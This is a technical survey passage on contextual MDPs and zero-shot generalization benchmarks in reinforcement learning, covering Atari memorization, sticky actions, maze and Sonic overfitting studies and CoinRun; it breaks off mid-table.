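# Contextual MDPs and Benchmarks for Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning

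## Contextual MDPs and the split between training and test contexts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. For much of the field's recent history, researchers trained and scored an agent in the same environment, which elsewhere in machine learning would count as testing on the training data. Agents with excellent scores often failed when a researcher altered the environment slightly or changed only the random seed used to set it up. A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical description of a family of related environments, which lets a researcher train an agent on some members of the family and test it on others. Zero-shot generalization is the agent's performance in these held-out environments without further training in them.

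The CMDP builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T and a distribution p over starting states. At each step the agent picks an action, the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to the end. Often the agent does not see the whole state. For example, a robot's camera shows only what is in front of the robot. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers such cases by adding a set of observations O and an observation function φ, which turns each state into what the agent sees.

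### The definition

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a CMDP as the tuple

M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

The new element is C, the set of contexts. A context c can be a random seed, an identification number or a list of physical parameters. The full state of the environment is a pair (s′, c), where the underlying state s′ holds whatever changes from moment to moment, such as the positions of objects in a game. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a context from p(c) and then a starting state from p(s′|c). Rewards, transitions and observations may depend on the context, but the set of actions must be the same in every context.

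So far this is a POMDP whose state has two parts. It becomes contextual when the transition function assigns zero probability to moving from a state with one context to a state with another, so the context can change only between episodes. Fixing the context gives a single environment, like a level in a game, which Kirk and colleagues call a context-MDP.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects to the condition that context stay fixed within an episode, because real conditions change during one. A robot that steps off a paved path to let a pedestrian pass meets different friction on the grass, and its movements drain its battery. The CMDP can represent both changes, but only in the underlying state s′, where they no longer count as context. A benchmark that splits its contexts into training and test sets will therefore not hold them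 out.

### Zero-shot policy transfer and the generalization gap

To split a family, choose a subset C′ of the contexts, keep everything else, and rescale the context distribution so that the probabilities in the subset add up to one. Write G(π, c) for the return that policy π can expect in the single environment with context c. The expected return over the subset is then the weighted average

J(π, C′) = Σ p(c) G(π, c) / Σ p(c), with both sums over the contexts in C′.

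A zero-shot policy transfer problem consists of a CMDP, a set of training contexts C_train, and a set of test contexts C_test. The learning algorithm gets a fixed budget of steps or episodes in the training contexts and no data from the test contexts. Its task is to produce the policy with the highest J(π, C_test).

The policy in this definition takes as input all the observations and actions so far in the current episode. An agent can therefore use the first few steps to work out what sort of level it is in and adjust its behaviour, but it cannot carry anything over from one test episode to the next. Kirk and colleagues also allow a variant in which the algorithm chooses which contexts to train on, as long as they all come from C_train.

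The training and test sets need not be disjoint. In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, the usual protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full distribution, which formally includes those 200. Even an unseen context can put the agent in a situation it could have reached during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a small grid of four rooms in which the context fixes the agent's starting square and direction, the goal and the doorways. If a test context changes only the starting square, the agent could have walked to that square during training, but no sequence of actions in training could have led to a grid with different doorways.

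*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) used the term "zero-shot domain adaptation" for an agent that learns in a source environment and then acts, without retraining, in a target environment that looks different. Kirk and colleagues credit that work as one origin of their term. "Zero-shot reinforcement learning" has since also acquired a narrower meaning. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it refers to a family of MDPs that share their states, actions and dynamics and differ only in the reward function. That framework also prohibits planning at test time, which the CMDP definition does not prohibit.

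The usual measure of how much performance an agent loses on the way from training to test is the generalization gap:

GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

Irpan and Song (2019) had defined much the same quantity in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. Theirs was the expected difference between the average return over n sampled environments and the average over the full distribution. They assumed that training and test environments come from the same distribution, an assumption the survey's version drops.

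A small gap between training and test performance is not necessarily good. Suppose three policies, with invented scores, play a game in which every level gives 10 points for reaching the exit and none otherwise.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy A | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy B | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The random policy reaches the exit by chance in one level out of twenty, in both the training and test sets, so its gap is zero. Policy B has the widest gap and the highest test return. Ranking the three policies from smallest gap to largest exactly reverses their ranking by test return, so choosing by the last column alone would select the worst policy.

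The gap can still be useful. Kirk and colleagues point out that benchmark tasks often look little like the tasks for which people will eventually use an agent, and that scores in reinforcement learning vary widely with tuning. A user who has to trust that performance in deployment will stay close to performance in training may reasonably choose policy A over policy B and give up half a point. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting test return first and the gap beside it, as a tie-breaker or a form of assurance. That seems right, but they also caution that the size of the gap means little if rewards differ in scale between the training and test sets, and that a small gap can hide a real failure to generalize if the test levels are easier.

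The formula also shows why the question went unnoticed for so long. Test return equals training return minus the gap. When the training and test environments are identical, the gap is zero by construction, so the only way to raise test return is to raise training return.

### The 2015 model with a hidden context

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the CMDP for a different problem. Its running example is a website designed to hold a visitor's attention. The visitor's reactions depend on age, gender, location and device, which stay fixed during a visit and may all be unobserved. The paper defines a CMDP as a tuple (C, S, A, M(c)), where M maps each context to an ordinary MDP over the same states and actions. The definition allows the context to be observed, but the paper studies only hidden contexts, whose number is small and known.

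Their algorithm clusters records of past visits into one model per context. When a new visitor arrives, the algorithm explores for a while, classifies the visitor from that partial record, and follows the best policy for the matching model until the visit ends. The measure of success is regret, which is the return of an agent that knew the context from the start minus the algorithm's return, summed over all episodes. The algorithm loses some return in every new episode until it recognizes the visitor, so regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

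This set-up holds out no contexts for testing. The guarantees assume that the algorithm has already seen each context often enough to model it, so it only has to identify which familiar type of visitor has come. In zero-shot transfer, the agent must handle a type that was absent from its training.

Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, moved closer to that question. The agent sees the context before each episode, as a doctor sees a patient's baseline measurements before treatment. Contexts can vary continuously, so a new patient will seldom match an earlier one exactly. They assume that similar contexts have similar dynamics and rewards, which lets an algorithm pool experience from a small neighbourhood of contexts. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of episodes with poor results still grows at least in proportion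 to the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover the context space, which rises exponentially with the number of context dimensions. With ten neighbourhoods along each dimension, for example, covering six dimensions takes a million neighbourhoods.

Kirk and colleagues concede a similar point about their own definition, which assumes no shared structure between contexts. It is easy to construct a CMDP in which training in one set of environments doesn't help in the test environments. Successful zero-shot transfer therefore depends on a further assumption about how the contexts resemble one another, whether or not the benchmark's designers state it.

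The formulation that includes the context in the state comes from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). In that paper, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues trained agents on a sampled subset of contexts and scored them on the full family. They also argued that a finite set of training levels creates a hidden uncertainty of its own. Hallak and colleagues had rejected this formulation because a constant inside the state splits the state space into pieces with no transitions between them, and they thought it more compact to keep a separate model for each context. Their objection is fair when the goal is to estimate transition probabilities, but the disconnected pieces are convenient for building a test set because each one can be held out. Kirk and colleagues kept the formulation of Ghosh and colleagues and added test contexts that may come from a different distribution, as well as an explicit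 choice between visible and hidden contexts.

### What a context can change

A context can affect four things, and benchmarks differ mainly in which of them they vary. Kirk and colleagues give a driving example of each to show how the formalism applies outside games.

- State variation changes the starting situation or the layout: the car drives in a different city.
- Observation variation changes how the same situation looks: the same street at night or in rain.
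- Dynamics variation changes the consequences of actions: braking on ice takes longer than braking on dry asphalt.
- Reward variation changes what counts as success: today's passenger wants to go to the airport.

A single cause can produce several of these kinds of variation. Rain, for example, changes both the view through the windscreen and the grip of the tyres. State and observation variation are the most common among the 55 environments in the survey, largely because rearranging or repainting objects takes less engineering than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

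Whether the agent can see the context matters a great deal. The context is observed if each observation contains c alongside whatever else the agent sees. Biedenkapp calls a policy "context-aware" if it receives the context and "context-oblivious" if it does not, and notes that appending the context to the agent's input helps some algorithms more than others. An environment can still be partially observable when the context is observed. For example, a driver who knows the weather and the destination still cannot see round the corner.

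Whether observing the context helps an agent generalize also depends on what the context represents. An agent that has driven on roads with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4 can infer something about a new road with a coefficient of 0.3. It can't infer anything about a new level from its random seed, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated levels. Showing the agent the seed would help it memorize the training levels but wouldn't help it on new ones.

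### The principle of unchanged optimality

A low test score may not measure an agent's ability to generalize if the agent cannot see something that determines which action is best. Irpan and Song therefore ask benchmark designers to follow the principle of unchanged optimality, which requires that a single policy be optimal in every training and test environment.

In supervised learning, a single classifier can usually be correct in every context. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone brightens or mirrors it. Similarly, new wall textures in a game don't change the best move, so one policy can be optimal with all of them. This may not be possible when the contexts differ in physics that the agent cannot observe. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent receives the positions and velocities of its joints at one instant. Gravity affects their acceleration, which the agent cannot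 determine from a single instant. If strong and weak gravity require different movements, no policy that uses only the current observation can be optimal under both.

The smallest example has two contexts. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is at the left end or the right end with equal probability. Nothing in view shows which. The agent must commit to one side, and it receives a reward of 1 if it chose correctly and 0 otherwise. Say it goes left with probability q. Its expected return is

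½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½,

whatever the value of q. An agent that could see the context would score 1. Biedenkapp gives the same problem in algebraic dress, with a binary action, a binary context and a reward equal to the exclusive-or of the two.

Now suppose each of a hundred training levels has its own wallpaper, unrelated to the side the goal is on. A large enough network can memorize which wallpaper goes with which side and score 1 in training. On new wallpaper its score falls back to ½, so the gap is 0.5. No policy can score above ½ on the test levels, so an algorithm can close the gap only by lowering the training return. An algorithm that made the agent ignore wallpaper would do this, reducing the training return to ½ and leaving the test return unchanged. A paper that reported only the gap could present this as a success.

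Irpan and Song describe two ways to restore the principle. The designer can show the agent the context, for instance by adding the gravity constant to its observations, or let the policy use its history. In the corridor, suppose that the agent no longer has to commit, that each end is five steps from the middle, and that the goal becomes visible only on arrival. An agent with memory can walk five steps left and, if the goal isn't there, ten steps right, reaching it on step 15. If an episode lasts 20 steps and the reward depends only on reaching the goal, this policy earns the full reward in both contexts and the principle holds. If an episode lasts only 12 steps, the agent can't check both ends and the principle fails again. A deterministic policy that sees only its current position can't do this search, because one step from the left end it would have to walk left on the way out and right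 on the way back.

Even when the principle fails, some policy still has the best average return over all contexts, and Irpan and Song accept that this policy may be good enough for someone who wants robustness. They object that the policy with the best average return on a few training contexts then no longer indicates the best policy for the whole family, and that such a benchmark comes closer to testing memorization. The principle matters most when the reward varies between contexts. Better generalization won't get a self-driving car to its passenger's destination if the car has no information about where that is, so a benchmark that changes the goal has to give the agent some sign of the new one.

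### Seed-based environments and their three protocols

Kirk and colleagues divide environments by how much control a researcher has over the contexts. In a seed-based environment, the researcher chooses only a random seed, which a generator turns into a level. In a controllable environment, the researcher sets the factors individually, such as the colour scheme, the number of obstacles and the friction coefficient.

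A seed can also determine chance events within an episode, such as dice rolls, and researchers differ on how to treat such seeds. Irpan and Song consider the distinction between randomness within one environment and differences between environments a matter of viewpoint, because fixing every random draw in advance turns one random environment into a large family of deterministic ones. Kirk and colleagues do not count these seeds as contexts, because nobody can choose how dice fall in the real world.

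A seed carries no information about the level it generates, so an experimenter using a seed-based environment can vary only the number of training levels. This leaves three possible protocols.

The first protocol trains the agent on one level and tests it on all of them. Nothing in the training data separates the rules of the game from features specific to that level, so a good test score would have to come from knowledge or assumptions the agent had before training. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that used this protocol, and attributed its absence to the difficulty. It does occur in controllable environments where only the appearance changes, often to mimic training a robot in one simulator and then using it in a real room.

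An agent trained on a small enough set of levels can do well on them by memorizing, and testing it on the full distribution will reveal this. Repeating the experiment with more training levels also shows how many an agent needs before its test return approaches its training return. Kirk and colleagues call this quantity context efficiency and compare it to sample efficiency.

The third protocol trains on all seeds except a few held out for testing. When the generator can produce a very large number of levels, the agent rarely sees one twice, and memorizing individual levels stops helping. The gap between training and test scores should therefore be small, and the test score reflects how well the training algorithm handles variety. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a test of generalization only in a weak sense. They would still make it the default for all of reinforcement learning, replacing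 the practice of scoring agents on the environment they trained in.

A researcher cannot use any of the three to find out why an agent failed. A new seed may change the layout, colours and number of enemies at once, so the researcher cannot attribute a drop in test return to any one of these changes. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue against benchmarks that rely on seeds alone and prefer hybrids. One hybrid is MiniHack, a toolkit for building dungeon levels. A researcher can specify any part of a level in a description language and leave the rest to the generator.

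### Friction and gravity: three kinds of test

With controllable factors, a researcher can choose where the test contexts lie relative to the training contexts. The survey illustrates this with two factors, friction f and gravity g. In half of the training design, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the other half, gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a plot of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet at (1, 1). The agent therefore trains with low friction and with low gravity, but never with both at once.

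| Test context (f, g) | Friction in trained range | Gravity in trained range | Pair in training set | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | yes | yes | yes | interpolation |
| (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes | interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) | yes | yes | no | combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | yes | yes | no | combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | no | yes | no | extrapolation in friction |
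| (1.1, 1.5) | no | no | no | extrapolation in both |

Interpolation means testing inside the region that training covered. Combinatorial interpolation tests new combinations of values, with each factor still within its trained range. In extrapolation, at least one factor is outside its trained range.

The survey's definition of combinatorial interpolation needs a small correction because it excludes the survey's own examples. Kirk and colleagues define the category by the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains it. For the two lines, the hull is a triangle containing the pairs within the trained ranges whose values add up to at least 1.5. Their example pairs, (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), add up to 1.4 and 1.0, so both lie outside it. Defining the category by the range of each factor, as in the table, fits the examples.

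A new combination of factor values can also be a harder test than the word "interpolation" suggests. Friction slows an object sliding on a flat surface at a rate proportional to f times g. In training, that product never falls below 0.5, but at (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25. Each factor is within its training range, yet the object slows at half the lowest rate the agent has experienced. Whether a test interpolates or extrapolates therefore depends partly on which quantities the designer chose as the factors.

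Some factors, such as type of fruit, have no order, so the only way to interpolate is to recombine values the agent has already seen. Higgins and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to collect oranges in blue rooms and avoid apples in red rooms, and then encounters oranges in red rooms and apples in blue rooms. Extrapolation would mean encountering a fruit that never appeared in training. Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered factor as probably the easiest, followed by new combinations of unordered values, then extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally a wholly new unordered value as the hardest.

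Recent work still uses these distinctions, often in a simpler form. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows the survey in dividing contexts into a training set, an interpolation set within the training distribution and an extrapolation set outside it, and allows no gradient updates during evaluation. A division into inside and outside does not clearly classify the pair (0.5, 0.5), which is within the range of both factors but outside the training distribution. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes the usual test of generalization as an unseen context that stays fixed for the episode.

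The width of the training set matters as well as its position. If the two lines were broad bands, the agent would see friction and gravity vary slightly at the same time, and it could begin to learn that they are independent. With only the lines, it has no evidence of that, and Kirk and colleagues expect every form of generalization to be harder. For values outside the trained range, they see no reason to expect standard methods to succeed unless the agent brings in prior knowledge, relies on built-in assumptions that suit the variation, or adapts during the episode.

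## Atari and other fixed games: high scores by memorization

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, runs dozens of Atari 2600 games, each with only one context. It gives an agent the screen images and the score. Researchers train an agent on a game such as *Space Invaders* and then report how well it plays the same game. In 2015 a neural-network algorithm, Deep Q-Networks (DQN), reached human-level scores in many of these games, and for years afterward the ALE was the standard benchmark in deep reinforcement learning.

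Atari games vary very little from one episode to the next. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original console had no source of random numbers and that the ALE starts every episode in the same state. In almost all the games, the same sequence of joystick actions therefore produces the same frames and score every time.

In a deterministic game with one starting state, an agent can score well by memorizing actions, without learning to play. An open-loop policy is a fixed list of actions that the agent carries out whatever appears on the screen. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what the agent observes. In such a game, the best open-loop policy scores exactly as much as the best closed-loop policy, because replaying the closed-loop policy's actions produces the same score.

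Researchers did not always see determinism as a defect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) described the deterministic Atari games as in some ways a best case for DQN's family of algorithms, because no noise interferes with learning. Such games are a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can learn at all, but a poor setting for finding out what it has learned.

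### The Brute

Some of Machado's co-authors had built an algorithm, the Brute, to show how well an agent could score by replay alone. The Brute stores its experience as a tree in which each node is a history, meaning everything the agent has done and seen since the episode began, and each branch is an action. An action taken after a given history always has the same result, so one try is enough to learn it.

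At the end of an episode, the Brute works backwards from the last node to the first. It gives each action a value equal to the reward that followed plus the best value known at the next node:

q̂(h, a) = r + max q̂(h′, b), with the maximum over the next actions b,

where h′ is the history after taking action a. Untried actions count as minus infinity. The value q̂ is thus a lower bound on the best possible return, and the Brute can always collect it by repeating a sequence it has already played.

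In the next episode, the Brute follows the best sequence so far and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. It is less likely to act randomly at nodes it has visited often. Suppose its best episode scored 50 points and ended when a shot hit the player at step 400. The Brute replays those steps until, in a later episode, a random move at step 390 dodges the shot and the score reaches 70. It then replays this longer sequence, without having learned that shots are dangerous.

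Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games. In their own tests, which used a different protocol and covered five games, the Brute beat DQN in two.

### Sticky actions

As a remedy, Machado and colleagues proposed making the controls slightly unreliable. At each frame, with probability ς = 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. A change of action takes effect exactly k frames late with probability ς^k(1 − ς). (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) The average delay is a third of a frame on a console that runs at 60 frames a second.

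A delay this short hardly affects a player who watches the screen, but it ruins a memorized sequence. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. After the first late action, the Brute has usually reached a history it has never visited, so its tree holds no values for it.

The scores below are averages after 50 million frames, first in the deterministic games and then with sticky actions. Sarsa(λ) is an older learning algorithm, used here with hand-designed visual features.

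| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute out of the three. This slightly understates the effect on Sarsa(λ), which lost between 10% and 19% in four of the five games, but the Brute clearly lost much more.

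Other researchers had randomized the start of each test episode. DQN's developers had the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, and another group started from random points in recorded human games. Everything after the start is still deterministic, and Machado and colleagues report that algorithms like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones does stop memorized action sequences from working, but it can also kill a competent player, for example by pushing the character off the edge of the pyramid in Q*bert. With sticky actions, the player has time to cancel the move.

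Sticky actions do not change the game itself, however. The maze has the same walls and the enemies start in the same places. In contextual MDP terms, there is still only one context, and the random action repeats are chance events within an episode. An agent can no longer memorize "press left at frame 212", but it can still memorize what to do at each place on its usual route or a few pixels off it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2020) calls sticky actions a superficial fix for this reason, since agents still keep encountering nearly identical states.

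Machado and colleagues did add some real variation in the same release of the ALE. It let researchers set the Atari console's mode and difficulty switches, which could change a game's rules or add new actions. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Farebrother and colleagues soon proposed using these modes to measure generalization, and found that L2 regularization and dropout, two standard methods against overfitting in supervised learning, helped agents learn features that generalized.

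### Memorizing mazes with arbitrary rewards

The Brute is an extreme case, and a critic could reply that nobody would deploy it. It matters more whether ordinary neural-network agents also memorize, and whether added randomness would reveal the memorization. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested both with a custom maze game, because Atari did not let the researchers control the levels.

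The agent sees the whole maze from above. Two objects are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode, so the best possible score is 2.1 in every maze. The agent loses 1 point if it runs out of time after 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The easiest version, BASIC, is an empty room of 9 × 9 squares. BLOCKS is a 13 × 13 room with eight obstacles, and TUNNEL is the same size but has internal walls that form corridors. A seed determines each maze, and the training and test seeds do not overlap.

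Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. In a second experiment, they flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with some probability, up to one half, and kept the normal rewards in the test mazes. The seed fixed the flips, so an object's reward was the same each time the agent returned to a given training maze. At a probability of one half, nothing the agent learns about an object in one training maze applies to another, so it can score well in training only by recognizing individual mazes.

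These are the results on BASIC for agents with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Each figure is the average for the three agents that did best in training.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random signs: training | Random signs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
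| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training score is perfect in every row, while the test score ranges from slightly below zero to perfect, so the training score alone doesn't distinguish these agents. With random signs, agents scored close to perfect on 1,000 mazes. Each maze has five objects, so the agents had stored the equivalent of up to 5,000 arbitrary signs. In an empty room, they could tell mazes apart only by the positions of the objects and the agent. The network clearly ran short of capacity only at 10,000 mazes, where a larger convolutional network still reached 1.6.

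The networks could memorize, but they still generalized when the rewards followed a rule. The larger network scored 2.1 on the test mazes after training on 10,000 normal ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a match between the network and the task. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, and in the normal game an object is worth the same wherever it lies. Fully connected networks, which lack this built-in sharing across positions, fitted the training mazes as well or slightly better. But after training on 1,000 mazes, they scored only 1.6 on the test mazes, compared with 2.0 for convolutional networks.

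*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar test that multiplies the rewards by random numbers between −1 and 1. The result depended on the task and the network. Some models memorized the random rewards perfectly, while another lacked the capacity to do so even with 100 training seeds.

### Why added randomness did not help

Zhang and colleagues then tried sticky actions, again with a repeat probability of 0.25, and random starting squares. They first used these methods during training, to see whether they would prevent memorization. Test scores rose a little, but on BASIC the agents still fitted small sets of random-sign mazes almost perfectly. On BLOCKS, the two methods together made it harder to fit a large number of random mazes but did not remove the overfitting.

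Zhang and colleagues next trained agents without added randomness and introduced it only when scoring them on their training mazes. This copies the usual Atari procedure, which uses sticky actions in place of a test set. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored high. Across repeat probabilities from 0 to 1, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as one trained on 10,000, although the first did far worse on the test mazes.

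The recorded paths show why. In one training maze, an agent that had trained on only 10 mazes tried to move right, but the environment repeated the agent's previous action and moved it up instead. The agent stepped back down, tried again, and finished with the maximum reward a few steps late. In an unseen maze, the same agent picked up one nearby object, then stayed in the same corner, repeatedly walking into walls until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table, which covers the memorized route and the squares beside it.

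Random starts detect memorization somewhat better than the paper's summary suggests. A start far from the memorized route could expose an agent trained on 10 mazes, but not one trained on many mazes with random rewards, because that agent had learned to navigate and had memorized only which objects to collect. Zhang and colleagues picked these example mazes by hand, so the paths illustrate the measured scores and are not separate evidence. They recommended keeping training and test levels separate even when the environment is noisy.

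### Sonic: held-out levels in a commercial game

The same month, *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark that did this with 58 levels from three existing *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, holding out 11 of them. The levels, called acts, are grouped into zones. Acts in the same zone mostly share textures and objects but differ in layout. The held-out acts all came from zones with more than one act, so an agent would mostly meet familiar objects in a new arrangement. The reward is proportional to how far right the character has moved, up to 9,000 at the end of the level, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed.

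The official test lets an algorithm play each test level for a million steps, about 18 hours of play, and keep learning as it plays, so the test is not zero-shot. The algorithm's score is the average over all those episodes. Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than zero-shot learning but harder than unlimited practice.

| Method | Uses the training levels | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
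| PPO | no | 1,489 |
| JERK | no | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | no | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, joint training | yes | 2,969 |
| PPO, joint training | yes | 3,128 |
| Humans, after two hours' practice | yes | 7,438 |

PPO and Rainbow (a descendant of DQN) are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Pretraining PPO on the 47 other levels roughly doubled its score, mostly by giving it a better starting point for further learning. Without further learning, performance on the test levels hardly improved after the first few million steps of joint training, although training took hundreds of millions of steps to converge.

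JERK is a script that ignores the screen. It tries simple movements, records the average reward of each action sequence and replays the best ones more and more often. It still beat PPO trained from scratch, even though the benchmark uses a version of sticky actions that delays an action by one frame with probability 0.25. Since the delay never exceeds one frame, and running right is often a good idea in Sonic, a sequence can still work when some of its actions are delayed. How much random repeats weaken open-loop play therefore depends on the game.

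### Observational overfitting

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) also used Sonic to illustrate what agents memorize. They trained agents on the 47 levels and produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the score and timer in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures. These are good guides to progress in a level the agent has seen before, because the timer advances as the character does and the background scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards.

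Song and colleagues also changed what the agents could see, which gives stronger evidence than saliency maps alone. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Both gains exceed the standard deviation between runs, which was 40, but test rewards stayed low, so the scoreboard accounts for only a small part of the failure on new levels.

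They call this observational overfitting: the agent fits features of the observation that have no bearing on the underlying dynamics. To study it in isolation, they keep one MDP and let the context change only the observation function,

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f(s) is the part of the image that has the same meaning in every level, such as the character and the enemies. g_θ(s) is the part specific to level θ, such as the background, and h combines the two. One policy can be optimal in all levels (the principle of unchanged optimality), so any drop in performance on new levels is due to the agent's failure to generalize.

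A linear version shows how the overfitting arises. The agent sees two encodings of the state, W_c s and W_θ s, where the first matrix is the same in every level and the second is random for each level. Neither encoding loses information, so an agent trained on a single level can compute the right action from the first, from the second, or from a blend with weights α and 1 − α. All of these policies behave identically in training, but only the one with α = 1 still works in a new level, where the second encoding is different. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part, so some generalization gap must remain.

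In simulations of the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. Adding layers to the network or widening it shrank the gap, even though extra linear layers do not enlarge the set of policies the network can represent. The gap therefore depends on both the benchmark and how training selects among equally good policies.

Atari screens contain the same kind of cue. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks trained to predict the reward from the screen. The network's output depended most on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. The paper recommends removing the score display when testing such networks on Atari. These networks predict rewards and do not choose actions, so the finding shows only that the cue is available to a network.

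### A fixed sequence of levels

By 2020, the ALE offered sticky actions as an option, and studies of generalization had moved to separate training and test levels. Researchers still used the older kind of score, however. Cobbe and colleagues left sticky actions off when they ran their own algorithm on the ALE for comparison, and *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) still lists results game by game for Alien, Breakout and other Atari titles, alongside those of a human and a random player. Such tables remain useful for comparing how well algorithms learn a given game.

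To measure what Atari-style training can hide, Cobbe and colleagues also replaced the usual random choice of level in the 16 Procgen games with a fixed sequence. Every episode began on the first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and the episode ended when it failed. An agent could in principle go on indefinitely, but it rarely got past the 20th level in any game, even on the easy setting.

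In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and the training curves looked like steady progress. The same agents were then tested on levels in random order, and they scored so low that Cobbe and colleagues concluded they had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". The agents had seen few levels and had practised them very unevenly, since an agent plays the first level in every episode but reaches the 15th only after completing the 14 before it. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes of the low scores.

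## CoinRun and Procgen: new levels from the same generator

The Sonic benchmark had only 58 levels to divide between training and testing. A level generator removes that limit. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karl Cobbe and four colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CoinRun, a game that generates a different level from each random seed. Researchers can train an agent on any number of levels and still have unseen ones for testing.

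CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left and the only coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them that kill the character on contact. The coin gives the only reward, and an episode ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The agent sees a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels centred on the character. A still image does not show speed, which the agent needs to act well, so the designers painted two small squares in the corner to encode it.

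### How many levels CoinRun agents needed

The researchers trained nine agents with PPO. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while the ninth saw a new level in almost every episode, about two million levels in total. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with more levels practised each one less. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and scored each agent over 10,000 episodes, without further training.

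All of these experiments used two convolutional networks. Nature-CNN is the three-layer network that DQN used on Atari. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: test | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
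| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
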